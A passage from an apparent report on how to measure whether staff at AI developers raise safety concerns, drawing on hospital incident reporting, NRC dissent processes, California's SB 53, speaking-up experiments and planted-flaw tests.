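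| Proposed change to an evaluation rule | The exact wording, the author and later edits | Ideas that somebody suggested aloud and then dropped, and whoever had the idea if a colleague typed it up |
| Request to stop a run | The time, the stated reason and the result | Requests by phone or across a desk, and runs that people quietly stopped themselves |
| Safety project begun without assignment | Code, computing time and documents | Early conversations, and work that somebody presented as routine |

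Each of these traces can come from required or discretionary acts, so an assessor still has to code them.

The biggest gap in company records is spoken concerns. Someone who tells a colleague that an agent's scores look suspicious may get the problem fixed in ten minutes without leaving a record. A team whose members talk easily could therefore leave fewer records than one whose members file reports because nobody listens to them.

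A survey can indicate how many concerns the records miss. In the earlier survey example, 48 people said they had raised their latest concern with someone who could act on it. If the company's records for the same four weeks held six reports, they would be capturing roughly one concern in eight. An assessor could also ask a few randomly chosen teams to log spoken concerns for two weeks, although people who know about the log may speak up more often or less often than usual.

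### Why a raw count is ambiguous

The number of records depends on at least four things:

expected records = H × n × v × w

The expected number of records is H × n × v × w, where H is the number of hazards, n is the share that staff notice, v is the share of those that they raise with someone who could act, and w is the share of raised concerns that leave a record. With 100 hazards and shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the company would expect 12 records. It would expect 24 if the number of hazards doubled, or if a manager asked people to put concerns in writing and w rose to 0.8. Neither change would mean that staff had become more willing to speak up, which v measures.

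The best-known example is *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), which compared drug errors across eight hospital units. Detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings, although Edmondson had expected fewer errors in better-led units. She concluded that the detected rate reflected both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them, and that willingness might matter more where errors had serious consequences.

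According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse there said she was made to feel like a naughty two-year-old after a mistake. Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

With only eight units, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The correlation here also cannot rule out the possibility that the better-led units really did make more errors. Trained investigators avoided common-method bias by measuring errors separately from Edmondson's survey, but they still relied partly on what nurses chose to tell them.

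Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009) later studied the question in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, using 18 months of patient-safety incident reports that acute hospitals in England sent to a central national system. Hospitals that reported more incidents scored better on safety culture in a separate staff survey and had better risk-management ratings. A smaller share of their reports concerned slips, trips and falls, which suggests that their staff also reported less obvious incidents. Reporting rates had no apparent relation to mortality.

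In March 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency, which ran the system, began publishing a summary for each health service organisation. It told the organisations that high and consistent reporting tended to go with other signs of a stronger safety culture (National Patient Safety Agency, 2009).

A later and larger analysis, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015), advised against using incident reporting rates to judge hospitals. It covered 5.9 million reports from a decade but compared hospitals using only those from 2011. According to Howell and colleagues, Hutchinson and colleagues had attributed the lack of a link with patient outcomes to low reporting. Reporting has since passed a million incidents a year, yet Howell and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.01 between reporting rate and mortality.

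Hospitals received more reports where staff said that the employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told staff about incidents (0.23), gave feedback on changes (0.20) and kept reports confidential (0.17). They received fewer where staff said that the employer punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are small, and even the largest accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in reporting between hospitals. A high count is therefore weak evidence of an open culture, and it is not evidence of low mortality.

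Low counts are also hard to trust. *Accident Under-Reporting and Safety Climate* cites research, including a 2008 study by Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, suggesting that official figures may severely underestimate injuries at work. The 2008 study examined whether an organisation's safety climate affects how much it under-reports. *Organizational safety climate* used survey data from 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that how supervisors enforced safety predicted under-reporting of accidents by employees more consistently than the organisation's overall safety climate did. If this holds at AI developers, one company's count may combine groups that report most of what they see with groups that report very little.

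### From a count to a rate

Suppose a review lists all the hazards that each of two research teams could have noticed over the past quarter. Team A reported 12 of its 40 hazards, and team B reported 3 of its 4. Team A made four times as many reports, but its reporting rate was 30 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for team B.

The accuracy of the rate depends on the list of hazards. Reviewers should work from the logs and messages the team had at the time. Like the coders, they should not know the outcome. They also should not know which hazards anyone raised, or they may call a hazard noticeable just because someone noticed it. The review should include a random sample of ordinary runs as well as past incidents.

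Reports that do not match anything on the list need the same scrutiny. If team A had also raised five genuine hazards that the reviewers missed, those five would be added to both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate would be 17 of 45, or 38 per cent.

Two reviewers working separately can estimate how many hazards they both missed. Suppose the first finds 24 hazards in team A's runs and the second finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's hazards. If she also found half of all the hazards, there were 40 in total:

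estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

The two lists contain 32 different hazards, so the estimate implies eight more that neither reviewer found. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The method assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. If both reviewers find the obvious hazards and miss the subtle ones, the estimated total will be too low and the team's reporting rate will look too high. Planting faults avoids this problem because the assessor knows how many were planted.

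An easier option is to divide the number of reports by the amount of work, such as the number of training runs. Howell and colleagues used reports per 100 hospital admissions, and the median across hospitals was 5.87 in 2011. This rate doesn't adjust for how dangerous the work is, so a team that runs agents with internet access will meet more hazards per run than one that trains small models offline.

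Team B's 75 per cent is also very uncertain. If we treat its four hazards as a random sample of those it meets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, compared with about 17 to 47 per cent for team A. If the two teams were equally likely to raise any given hazard, a split at least this favourable to team B would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The data favour team B, but not strongly enough to justify rewarding it or criticising team A.

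The calculation also assumes that the hazards are independent. If three of team B's four hazards came from one leaky sandbox, and the same engineer raised all three, the assessor has learned about only one engineer and one sandbox from those three. Estimating a rate near 75 per cent to within 10 points either way would take about 72 hazards, which would take team B four and a half years to accumulate at four a quarter. It is usually better to combine similar teams, or to publish the counts with the interval and without a ranking.

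### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two formal processes for staff who disagree with it on technical grounds. Staff use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft document, and the differing professional opinion programme to object to a position the agency has already adopted. An AI developer could use the first for launch reviews and the second for rules already in force.

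A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps for a differing professional opinion:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor or with the managers responsible. The NRC expects this to settle most issues.
2. If it does not, the employee files a form describing the agency's position, their own view, the likely consequences and the alternatives. They also rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.
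3. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days, and may spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement.
4. The agency sets up a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, one of them from a list of names the employee may supply. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee and reports within 75 business days.
5. A senior manager decides within 30 business days and gives written reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.
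6. The employee can appeal to the agency's chief executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

The time limits are goals, and those before the appeal add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks. Senior officials can act sooner if an opinion appears to identify an immediate danger to the public. An AI developer would need a much faster standard process. At OpenAI in 2026, two weeks passed between the June alert and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the NRC's screening stage alone could have taken nearly all of that time.

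Non-concurrence is tied to the schedule of the document being disputed. A directive from the NRC (2020) limits its use mainly to people who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft, or whose sign-off it needs. The employee writes down the objection and the supervisor reads it. If the employee wants a written answer, the supervisor adds comments and a coordinator drafts the agency's response. Everyone signing off on the document then sees the exchange. Except in rare circumstances, the agency cannot issue the document until a senior manager has approved the outcome.

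The form records whether the employee eventually agreed, continued to object, accepted some changes but still objected, or dropped the matter. It also records whether the agency withdrew the document. An employee can instead ask to be taken off the sign-off list, which does not count as a non-concurrence and removes their name from the official copy. A company that copied the process should log these requests too, or some dissent will look like agreement.

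Staff rarely use the more formal route. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, an average of two or three a year. It had issued 24 decisions, one employee had withdrawn a case, and the other three cases were presumably still open. Few employees had direct experience of the process, but only 15 per cent said in a survey that they would be unwilling to use it.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much staff disagree. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC evaluation, notes that the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year and that nobody can measure how many disagreements people resolve in the ordinary course of work. The NRC recommends informal discussion but does not require anyone to track it or keep notes. Harrison concludes that the number of formal cases can rise or fall for good or bad reasons,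 so it does not measure how well the processes work.

Formal dissents also do not always call for more caution. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes an NRC employee who objected to five violations that inspectors had recorded at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska. The employee argued that the plant had not broken any regulatory requirement because none applied, and the review panel agreed. Although this technical dissent succeeded, an assessor counting acts for safety would have to check its purpose before including it.

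Evaluations of the two processes have been mixed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* called that process a valuable tool that generally worked as intended but could be improved. Harrison's project gathered more than 400 concerns about the two processes from interviews, written comments and earlier assessments. Employees who had filed objections mostly doubted that the processes were effective, while the managers who decided cases mostly complained about how much staff time the processes took. The tracking systems held data confirming that cases were slow, but none that could test the other complaints. Seven years later, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) was still recommending faster handling and ways to settle disagreements without escalation.

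Critics outside the agency were harsher. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) drew on a 100-page internal study by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for many years. Utility Dive cites a separate report by the Better Government Association, which warned that the NRC had played down employees' safety concerns and that staff did not feel comfortable raising them. Apparently, even when an agency has detailed procedures and a large majority of staff are willing in principle to use them, some of the people who know those procedures best can still fear reprisals.

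### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires some AI developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. This requirement applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Covered employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

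The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing. To update an anonymous reporter, a company needs a two-way system, such as one the reporter logs in to with a case number and passcode.

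The channel's main weakness as a measure of discretionary behaviour is that the law guarantees it only to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These are the people most likely to have a duty to report already. A capabilities researcher who notices a leaky sandbox would probably not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law may protect their report to the authorities.

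The threshold for a report is also high. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI model evading its developer's control. Most odd logs and doubtful test results that staff notice will fall well short of this. A developer that wants early warnings should open the channel to all staff and contractors, and accept concerns of any size.

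SB 53 does not require companies to publish anything about how staff use these channels. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. The report will not cover concerns that stay inside a company, and it is unlikely to let readers compare developers.

A company could publish much more without identifying anyone, because the monthly updates and quarterly summaries already contain most of the information needed. A useful annual statement would give the number of people entitled to use the channel, the number of reports (split into required, discretionary and "cannot tell"), how quickly the company replied and what it did. If there were only three reports in a year, even a general description of their subjects could reveal who wrote them, so the company might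 have to combine several years of reports. Outside groups already rate companies' whistleblowing policies, but a policy cannot show whether anyone uses the channel or gets an answer.

### Measuring the response

Speed is the easiest part of the response to measure, but averages can hide the worst cases. Suppose a company receives ten reports, answers six in five days each and has left the other four open for 60 days. The average for closed cases is only five days because it leaves out the four open reports. A better figure to publish is the share of all reports that received a substantive answer within a set time, such as ten working days, which here would be 60 per cent. An automatic acknowledgement should not count as a substantive answer.

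The share of reports acted on also needs a definition. An assessor could sort reports by whether the company changed something, investigated and explained why it would change nothing, or did neither. The second outcome can be a good one, since some concerns are mistaken. Acting on every report would not necessarily show that a company listens well, because its staff might be raising only the concerns they knew managers would accept. Someone outside the team should judge a sample of the rejected reports on their merits.

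Explanations matter partly because someone who reports a concern may be missing some of the facts. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advises companies to reply promptly and, where appropriate, to tell reporters about the costs and risks of the alternatives they propose. It also recommends using investigators with enough AI expertise to evaluate the concern. The firm wants to protect its clients from legal trouble, but its advice would probably help reporters too.

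Harrison proposed that someone like an ombudsman talk to participants after every case about how satisfied they were with each stage. An AI developer should ask managers and reporters separately, since the NRC's experience suggests the two groups will complain about different things.

How the company later treats the reporter is the hardest to measure. An assessor can compare reporters' performance ratings, promotions, pay and departures over the next year or two with those of similar colleagues who did not report. Ratings from before the report matter because someone already in conflict with a manager may be more likely both to complain and to leave. There will usually be too few reporters for a precise estimate. If 3 of 12 leave within a year, the rate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 57 per cent. Personnel files also don't record subtler penalties, such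 as no longer being invited to meetings where decisions are made, so the assessor has to ask reporters about those.

The NRC's directive describes a way to collect some of this without exposing individuals. The office that runs the programme can ask the agency's Inspector General how many reprisal allegations staff made, how many led to investigations and how many were substantiated, without receiving details of the cases. A company could have an outside law firm or auditor supply the same three numbers. Those counts would not cover people who suffered reprisals and kept quiet, and nobody can track the career of a reporter who stays anonymous.

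### The cost of searching staff messages

Workplace chat contains many informal concerns that never reach a reporting channel, so an assessor may want to search it. A language model could now read years of messages and pick out each time somebody seemed worried about a run, even without an obvious keyword. This would fill part of the gap in the records but could also make staff more guarded.

People who learn that their employer is searching their messages for concerns may move to phone calls or private apps. The count would then fall even if they raised as many concerns as before, and the company would lose written warnings it might have needed. Others may stop raising concerns. The hospital studies did not examine message searches, so we can only guess at the size of this effect, but Howell and colleagues' results on confidentiality and punishment are consistent with it.

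Searching staff messages also threatens the anonymity of people who use anonymous reporting channels. A manager who has read an anonymous report could search the chat history for the same phrases and work out who wrote it. Debevoise advises companies to protect an anonymous reporter's identity throughout an investigation and, if investigators know the name, not to share it with others. That advice would be much harder to follow if an assessor kept an archive of messages in which staff expressed worries, sorted by author.

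It is safer to count only records that people created knowing others would review them, such as channel reports, launch-review notes and proposed rule changes. Staff should know beforehand what the assessor will count and who will see it. If an assessor needs chat messages, an outside team could ask volunteers for a limited sample, remove names before coding and delete the text afterwards. Volunteers may be more comfortable with scrutiny than their colleagues, so the sample would help assessors identify the kinds of concern that formal records miss, but not estimate how many concerns are missing.

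## Testing whether people speak up when they notice a fault

With surveys and company records, an assessor has to estimate how many hazards staff could have raised. In a test, the assessor creates the hazard, so they know there is something to report. Staff who don't report it either missed it or noticed it and kept quiet. Only the second is safety silence, so a good test also has to measure whether they noticed it.

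### The plank experiment

The hazard used in the test must look real without putting anyone in danger. In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) chose a plank. They rejected a busy road because it was too risky, and loose electrical wiring because participants could unplug the equipment without saying anything.

Participants believed they were in a study of creativity. They spent five minutes listing uses for a plank and four blocks of wood, and the instructions mentioned that the plank could carry at most 30 kg. A research assistant then asked them to help test a previous participant's ideas, including a footbridge. The participant laid the plank across two chairs, and the assistant announced that they would walk over it. The plank could actually hold at least 125 kg. If the participant objected, the assistant stayed off it.

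The researchers recorded whether participants questioned the walk before it happened, and afterwards used a questionnaire to find out whether they had been concerned. Anyone who had been concerned but said nothing counted as silent.

The team developed this version over three studies. In the first, the hazard came from sitting on the plank, and 40 per cent of participants spoke up when the instructions gave a weight limit, compared with 20 per cent when they gave none. In the second, only 42 per cent felt concerned, so the team lowered the stated limit and had the assistant walk across instead. *The sounds of safety silence* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) repeated the walking version with 404 people and analysed 392 of them.

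| | Final 2019 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned and spoke up | 26 | 155 |
| Concerned and silent | 25 | 154 |
| Unconcerned but spoke up | 7 | 32 |
| Unconcerned and silent | 17 | 51 |

In both studies, about half of the concerned participants spoke up. The team had adjusted the scenario until speaking up and staying silent were about equally common, which leaves room for an intervention to move the rate in either direction. The figure is therefore not a general rate, and a more frightening plank would presumably have produced a different one.

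The measure of concern is the weakest part of the method. People reported their concern after they had spoken up or stayed silent, and someone who had said nothing might conclude that they hadn't really been worried. That would make the voice rate among concerned people look too high. Concerned people spoke up more often than unconcerned people in both studies, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In the final 2019 study, 19 per cent of participants also misreported, only minutes later, whether they had spoken up.

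### Encouragement and timing

The 2021 study tested three ways to get people to speak up: making hazards more noticeable, making people feel responsible, and encouraging them to share their opinions. Only encouragement directly increased how much concerned participants talked about safety. With encouragement, they used about four more words from the researchers' list for detecting safety voice, on which the average participant scored 17.

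Two problems weaken this result. The list includes ordinary words such as "just", "so" and "you", and scores on it correlated at 0.95 with the total number of words a participant spoke, so encouraged people may only have talked more. The study also had no neutral group. The assistant told the other participants to keep their opinions to themselves and warned that sharing them might reduce their payment, so we can't tell whether encouragement raised scores or the threat lowered them.

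The evidence on timing is more useful. Of the 187 people who spoke up, 104 waited until the danger was imminent. Encouragement made people less likely to stay silent at the earliest stage, when the assistant first suggested a footbridge. At an AI developer, an early objection might take an afternoon to address, while the same objection on launch day could take far longer and meet much more resistance. An assessor should therefore record when people speak up as well as whether they do.

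Some participants hinted at a concern without giving a clear warning. One said, "Oh but, are you? Okay. No, that's fine." Noort and colleagues call this muted safety voice. Coders who can choose only "spoke" or "silent" can't record these hints, so a third label is worth adding.

### When nobody listens

The assistant in the plank experiment always gave way to an objection, but real colleagues may not. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, the same team (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) studied 172 transcripts of cockpit recordings and radio communication from accidents between 1962 and 2018. Flight crews raised a hazard in all but two. An accident counted if the crew made at least one such remark, but speaking up made up about 14 per cent of an average transcript.

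The team measured safety listening by coding responses in the three turns of conversation after each warning. A rejection scored −1, no response 0, a verbal acknowledgement 1 and immediate action 2. The average was 0.89, so crews mostly responded favourably, but 33 accidents involved repeated poor listening. Before Kalitta 808 stalled and crashed, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew concentrated on finding a strobe light for the landing.

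These recordings are good evidence that speaking up is not enough to prevent an accident. They can't show how often better listening would have prevented one, because they include no flights on which a warning worked. Some crews listened and still crashed. On SAS 751, the crew recognised the engine trouble but could not fix it because the engines had taken in ice.

Transcripts with poorer listening contained proportionally less speaking up, though listening accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation. But after airlines began to introduce teamwork training in the early 1980s, listening in these accidents improved while crews spoke up less. Noort and colleagues suggest that people whose colleagues listen don't need to repeat themselves. If so, an assessor who counts only warnings could mistake the effect of better listening for a decline in people's willingness to speak up.

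Two of the three researchers, Reader and Gillespie, have since helped develop a more detailed coding tool for listening, called EARS. It distinguishes six responses: implementing a suggestion, declining it, asking questions, elaborating on it, dismissing it and token listening. Declining counts as engaging with the concern. According to LSE, the London university where the team developed the plank experiment, the tool can measure how listening changes after an intervention, and other industries can adapt it.

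### A training trial in the operating theatre

Simulations can test professionals in conditions closer to their own work. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports a randomised trial in which 35 practising anaesthetists took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation. A control group of 36 took the workshop afterwards. The control group had unrelated teaching on resuscitation before the simulation, according to the trial's registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*.

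During the operation, a surgeon fell asleep, a nurse inappropriately switched on a speakerphone, and a colleague ordered the wrong treatment for an air bubble in a vein. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they spoke up during any of the three events.

Raemer and colleagues concluded that training alone was ineffective, but the trial was too small to establish that. Assuming that half of the untrained group would speak up, training would have had to raise the share to about 81 per cent for a trial of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A smaller but worthwhile improvement could easily have gone undetected.

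The discussions after the simulation are useful whether or not the training had an effect. The five hurdles that participants mentioned most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for experience and fear of repercussions. Familiarity with the other person was among both the most common hurdles and the most common enablers. Getting a second opinion also helped. An AI developer could act on this with little effort by naming a few people whom staff can ask for a second opinion when something looks wrong.

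*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* contrasts this trial with an earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, who found that anaesthetists improved after a similar workshop. Pian-Smith's team had told participants they would have opportunities to practise speaking up. Scores were still lower than the team expected, so even people who know what to look for don't always speak up.

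### Phishing tests in a large company

Many companies already test their staff with imitation phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company sent eight such emails to each of 14,733 employees and added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages.

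Employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 emails, or 9.4 per cent, and clicked on 5.7 per cent. About 29 per cent of participants reported at least one suspicious email of any kind. The reporting rate doesn't show how willing people were to speak up, because nobody measured how many recognised each email as suspicious. Someone who recognised an email as suspicious and deleted it and someone who never opened it both count as not reporting.

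Even so, a low individual reporting rate can be enough to protect a large company. If 50 people receive the same email and each has an independent 9.4 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 99 per cent. With five recipients, it is 39 per cent. An odd result that only one research team sees is closer to the five-person case.

The study also suggests that training can make people fall for more emails. Half of the participants were shown a training page if they fell for an email. That half fell for 2,730 emails in total, compared with 2,155 in the other half. One possible reason is that the page gave people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. An AI developer should therefore check whether any lesson it attaches to a test helps.

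Employees knew that the company ran phishing exercises, but it neither asked them to consent to this study nor debriefed them afterwards. The researchers received only anonymised data, and the company assured them that it would not use the data to assess performance. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments can waste time and create distrust. The company cancelled one planned email, which imitated fraud in the chief executive's name, after it caused confusion.

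### Planting a flaw at an AI developer

An AI developer could run a similar test by planting a harmless flaw in an evaluation report or launch checklist. For example, the summary of a report could give the number of dangerous prompts tested as 500, while the results table adds up to only 350. If the error were real, nobody would know how the model responded to the other 150. In a checklist, the box for "safeguards tested" could link to a log for an older version of the model.

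Noort and colleagues suggest a similar test for hospitals, in which a senior clinician could deliberately make a controlled hand hygiene error to see whether junior staff raise it. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *U Can't Touch This*, had a doctor deliberately break minor hygiene rules during simulated anaesthesia.

The planted flaw should be unmistakable once somebody notices it, and telling someone should be the only way to deal with it. The assessor should lock the report, because some reviewers will otherwise correct the flaw without telling anyone. The people who decide on the launch must work from a correct copy, and an executive with authority over the launch should approve the flaw in writing beforehand.

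The choice of readers determines what the test measures. A reviewer assigned to check the results table has a duty to report the error, so reporting it would be compliance. To measure discretionary behaviour, the assessor should give the document to people who read such documents in their ordinary work but have not been assigned to check the table.

I would not copy the phishing study's approach to consent. The company should ask staff whether they agree to take part in a six-month programme in which a few documents will contain planted flaws, without saying which ones. Anyone should be able to decline without giving a reason, preferably by telling the outside assessor rather than a manager. Advance notice will probably make people read more carefully, but staff who discover an undisclosed test may stop trusting the documents they work with.

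Only the assessor, the executive who approved the flaw, and the document's named author should know where the flaw is. The author is included because they might otherwise take the blame for it. At least one of the three must be available throughout the test to stop it at once if someone is about to delay real work or confront a colleague because of the flaw. If the assessor also wants to measure how well the people who receive reports listen, those people should not know which flaw is planted. They are then participants too and need to consent.

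Before revealing the flaw, the assessor asks every reader whether anything in the document looked wrong, what it was and whom they told. A reader who can describe the mismatch between 500 and 350 almost certainly noticed it, so this is better evidence of noticing than the plank experiment's question about concern. Some people may still hide that they noticed and kept quiet, so the estimate of silence is probably too low. The assessor should debrief everyone on the same day, explain the purpose and let them withdraw their data.

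Nobody should receive an individual score. The assessor needs names to arrange the debriefing and match answers to reports, but should delete them afterwards and give the company only group totals. The company should promise in writing not to use the test in performance reviews, even to reward people who spoke up, because in a small team a reward would reveal who had stayed silent.

### Reading the results

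Suppose 30 reviewers each read their own copy. Eighteen notice the flaw, and nine of those tell someone who could act:

share who noticed = 18 ÷ 30 = 60 per cent

voice among those who noticed = 9 ÷ 18 = 50 per cent

voice overall = 9 ÷ 30 = 30 per cent

The overall rate is the product of the other two. At another company, only ten out of 30 people might notice the flaw, but nine of them might speak up. Its overall rate would be the same, but its voice rate among those who noticed would be 90 per cent. The first company needs to find out why nine people kept quiet, while the second needs to find out why 20 missed the flaw. They may have been short of time or not known what a complete test looks like.

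With so few people, the figures are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 26 to 74 per cent for the 50 per cent figure and about 15 to 49 per cent for the 30 per cent figure. To estimate a rate near 50 per cent to within 10 points, the assessor would need about 96 people who noticed a flaw, or about 160 readers if 60 per cent of them notice. A large developer could reach this number over a year or two, but a small one probably could not without testing the same people repeatedly.

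The assessor should also give some readers a correct copy. In the first plank study, a fifth of participants objected even when the instructions gave no weight limit. If readers of the correct copy raise as many objections as readers of the faulty one, the group may be questioning everything rather than responding to the hazard.

The test can also measure whether recipients listen. If they correct the error after six of the nine reports, only 20 per cent of the 30 readings led to a correction. Coders can classify the other three responses with categories like those in EARS. A manager who asks for the prompt log and explains why the table is right has listened much better than one who replies "thanks" and does nothing.

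Giving each reviewer a separate copy prevents reviewers from influencing one another through their comments. If five people each had an independent 30 per cent chance of speaking up, there would be about an 83 per cent chance that at least one would. That figure may not apply to a shared document, where one comment may make the others unnecessary, or all five people may assume that somebody else has already raised the problem. A company that wants to know whether its usual review process works should also test whole review groups and count each group as one result.

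### Small flaws and large objections

What people stand to lose is the hardest thing to reproduce in a test. Participants in the 2021 plank study received £5 and had no career at stake. Reviewers at an AI developer have more to lose, but correcting a number in a table probably won't anger anybody. Opposing a launch could make colleagues lose months of work and the company lose a great deal of money. The crane engineer described by Widder and colleagues got a possible simulation fault investigated, but his manager threatened to fire him when he challenged a feature that a client wanted.

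A high score on small faults is therefore weak evidence that staff would oppose a launch. A low score is more worrying, since people who won't mention a wrong number seem unlikely to challenge an executive. Even that inference is uncertain, because some people may ignore small faults and save their effort for serious ones. None of these experiments tested whether people who report small faults also report large ones.

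An assessor could make the test more realistic by staging a rehearsal launch in which managers play their normal roles and a flaw would justify a delay. This would show whether staff can argue for a delay in front of their actual boss, although they would know that the launch was fictional and no product was waiting.

Loss of trust is the most serious risk. After several tests, an engineer who sees agents behaving strangely might assume it is another test and ignore it. The company can reduce this risk by running few tests, confining them to documents and never planting false alerts in live monitoring systems. Staff should also treat every flaw as real until the assessor says otherwise. I doubt the information from these tests would be worth the damage to trust at a company where staff already suspect that management is watching them.

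### Written scenarios

Written scenarios are cheaper and involve no deception. An assessor describes a situation and asks staff what they would do. The scenario can cover events that nobody could safely stage, such as discovering on launch day that a safeguard fails. The assessor can also randomly assign staff to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether a close colleague or the research director wants to launch.

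Suppose 200 people answer, and 60 per cent say they would object to the colleague compared with 45 per cent for the director. The difference of 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 29, would be reasonable evidence that seniority affects what people intend to do. It would not establish that 45 per cent would object to the director in practice, because saying so in a questionnaire has no consequences for them.

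The plank team also tried this approach before the 2021 experiment, in an online pilot with 237 people based on a video of the scenario. Encouragement was the only intervention with a direct effect on speaking up, as it later was in the laboratory. It multiplied the odds of speaking up by an estimated 25, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from under 2 to nearly 400, so the size of the effect was very uncertain. Written or filmed scenarios may therefore help a developer choose which changes to try, and a planted flaw can then be used to test whether those changes affect behaviour.

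## Judging a company from outside

Surveys, records and planted flaws all need the company's cooperation. Regulators, investors and prospective employees often have only public information. The psychologist Reader and colleagues call such evidence unobtrusive indicators of culture, because an assessor can collect it without questioning staff. Examples include employee reviews, court filings and executives' public statements. Employees can't tailor this evidence to please an assessor, but somebody produced each piece for another purpose and decided whether to release it.

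### How evidence gets out

Companies choose which policies to publish, and their choices partly reflect pressure and competition. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic was about to follow in late 2025, apparently unprompted by a scandal. The Information later reported that OpenAI had updated its policy after similar steps by Anthropic. The text of a policy can still be informative. Transformer noticed that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

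Most people who leave a company don't say publicly why. Those who do may have an audience, savings or a contract that lets them speak. An open letter shows how many people signed it, but usually not how many saw it and declined. Leaks depend on a journalist finding the story interesting, which favours scandals over doubtful test results. A lawsuit needs a legal claim, and a researcher whose warning was ignored but who kept the same job and pay probably has none. Settlements and private arbitration hide other disputes. Employee reviews are plentiful, but they mostly discuss pay, hours and managers, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to write them.

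The number of public dissents depends on three things:

public dissents = concerns × share left unresolved × share of those that somebody takes outside

Suppose staff at each of two companies have 200 serious concerns in a year. The first company resolves all but 5 per cent, and its staff feel free enough to make a fifth of the rest public, which gives 200 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2 public dissents. The second leaves half unresolved, but its staff are so afraid that they make only 2 per cent of those public, which gives 200 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 2. An outsider would see two public dissents at each company. If a company had none, an outsider couldn't tell from that whether it had resolved every concern or made its staff too afraid to speak publicly.

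Some evidence suggests that a public disclosure usually follows a failed internal attempt. A reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in the Transformer article that they usually raise concerns informally, often more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before approaching the media. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a 2021 report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that three quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the matter internally. Everyone in both groups eventually went outside the company, so this evidence can't show how often internal attempts fail.

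### What the EU code counts as a healthy culture

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations. Under Measure 8.3, these companies should promote a healthy risk culture, for which the measure lists seven example indicators.

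| Example indicator | How far it reaches discretionary behaviour |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff | Concerns what managers do, which may influence staff |
| Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Covers objections in meetings and reviews, but only as something the company allows |
| Risk assessors have suitable incentives and enough independence | Mostly concerns assigned duties |
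| Anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, aware of channels and familiar with the framework | Covers willingness to speak, not whether anyone spoke |
| Staff actively use internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on reports | Covers voice and listening, but misses spoken concerns |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Concerns information only |
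| The company does not retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks | Protects disclosure by publication or to the authorities |

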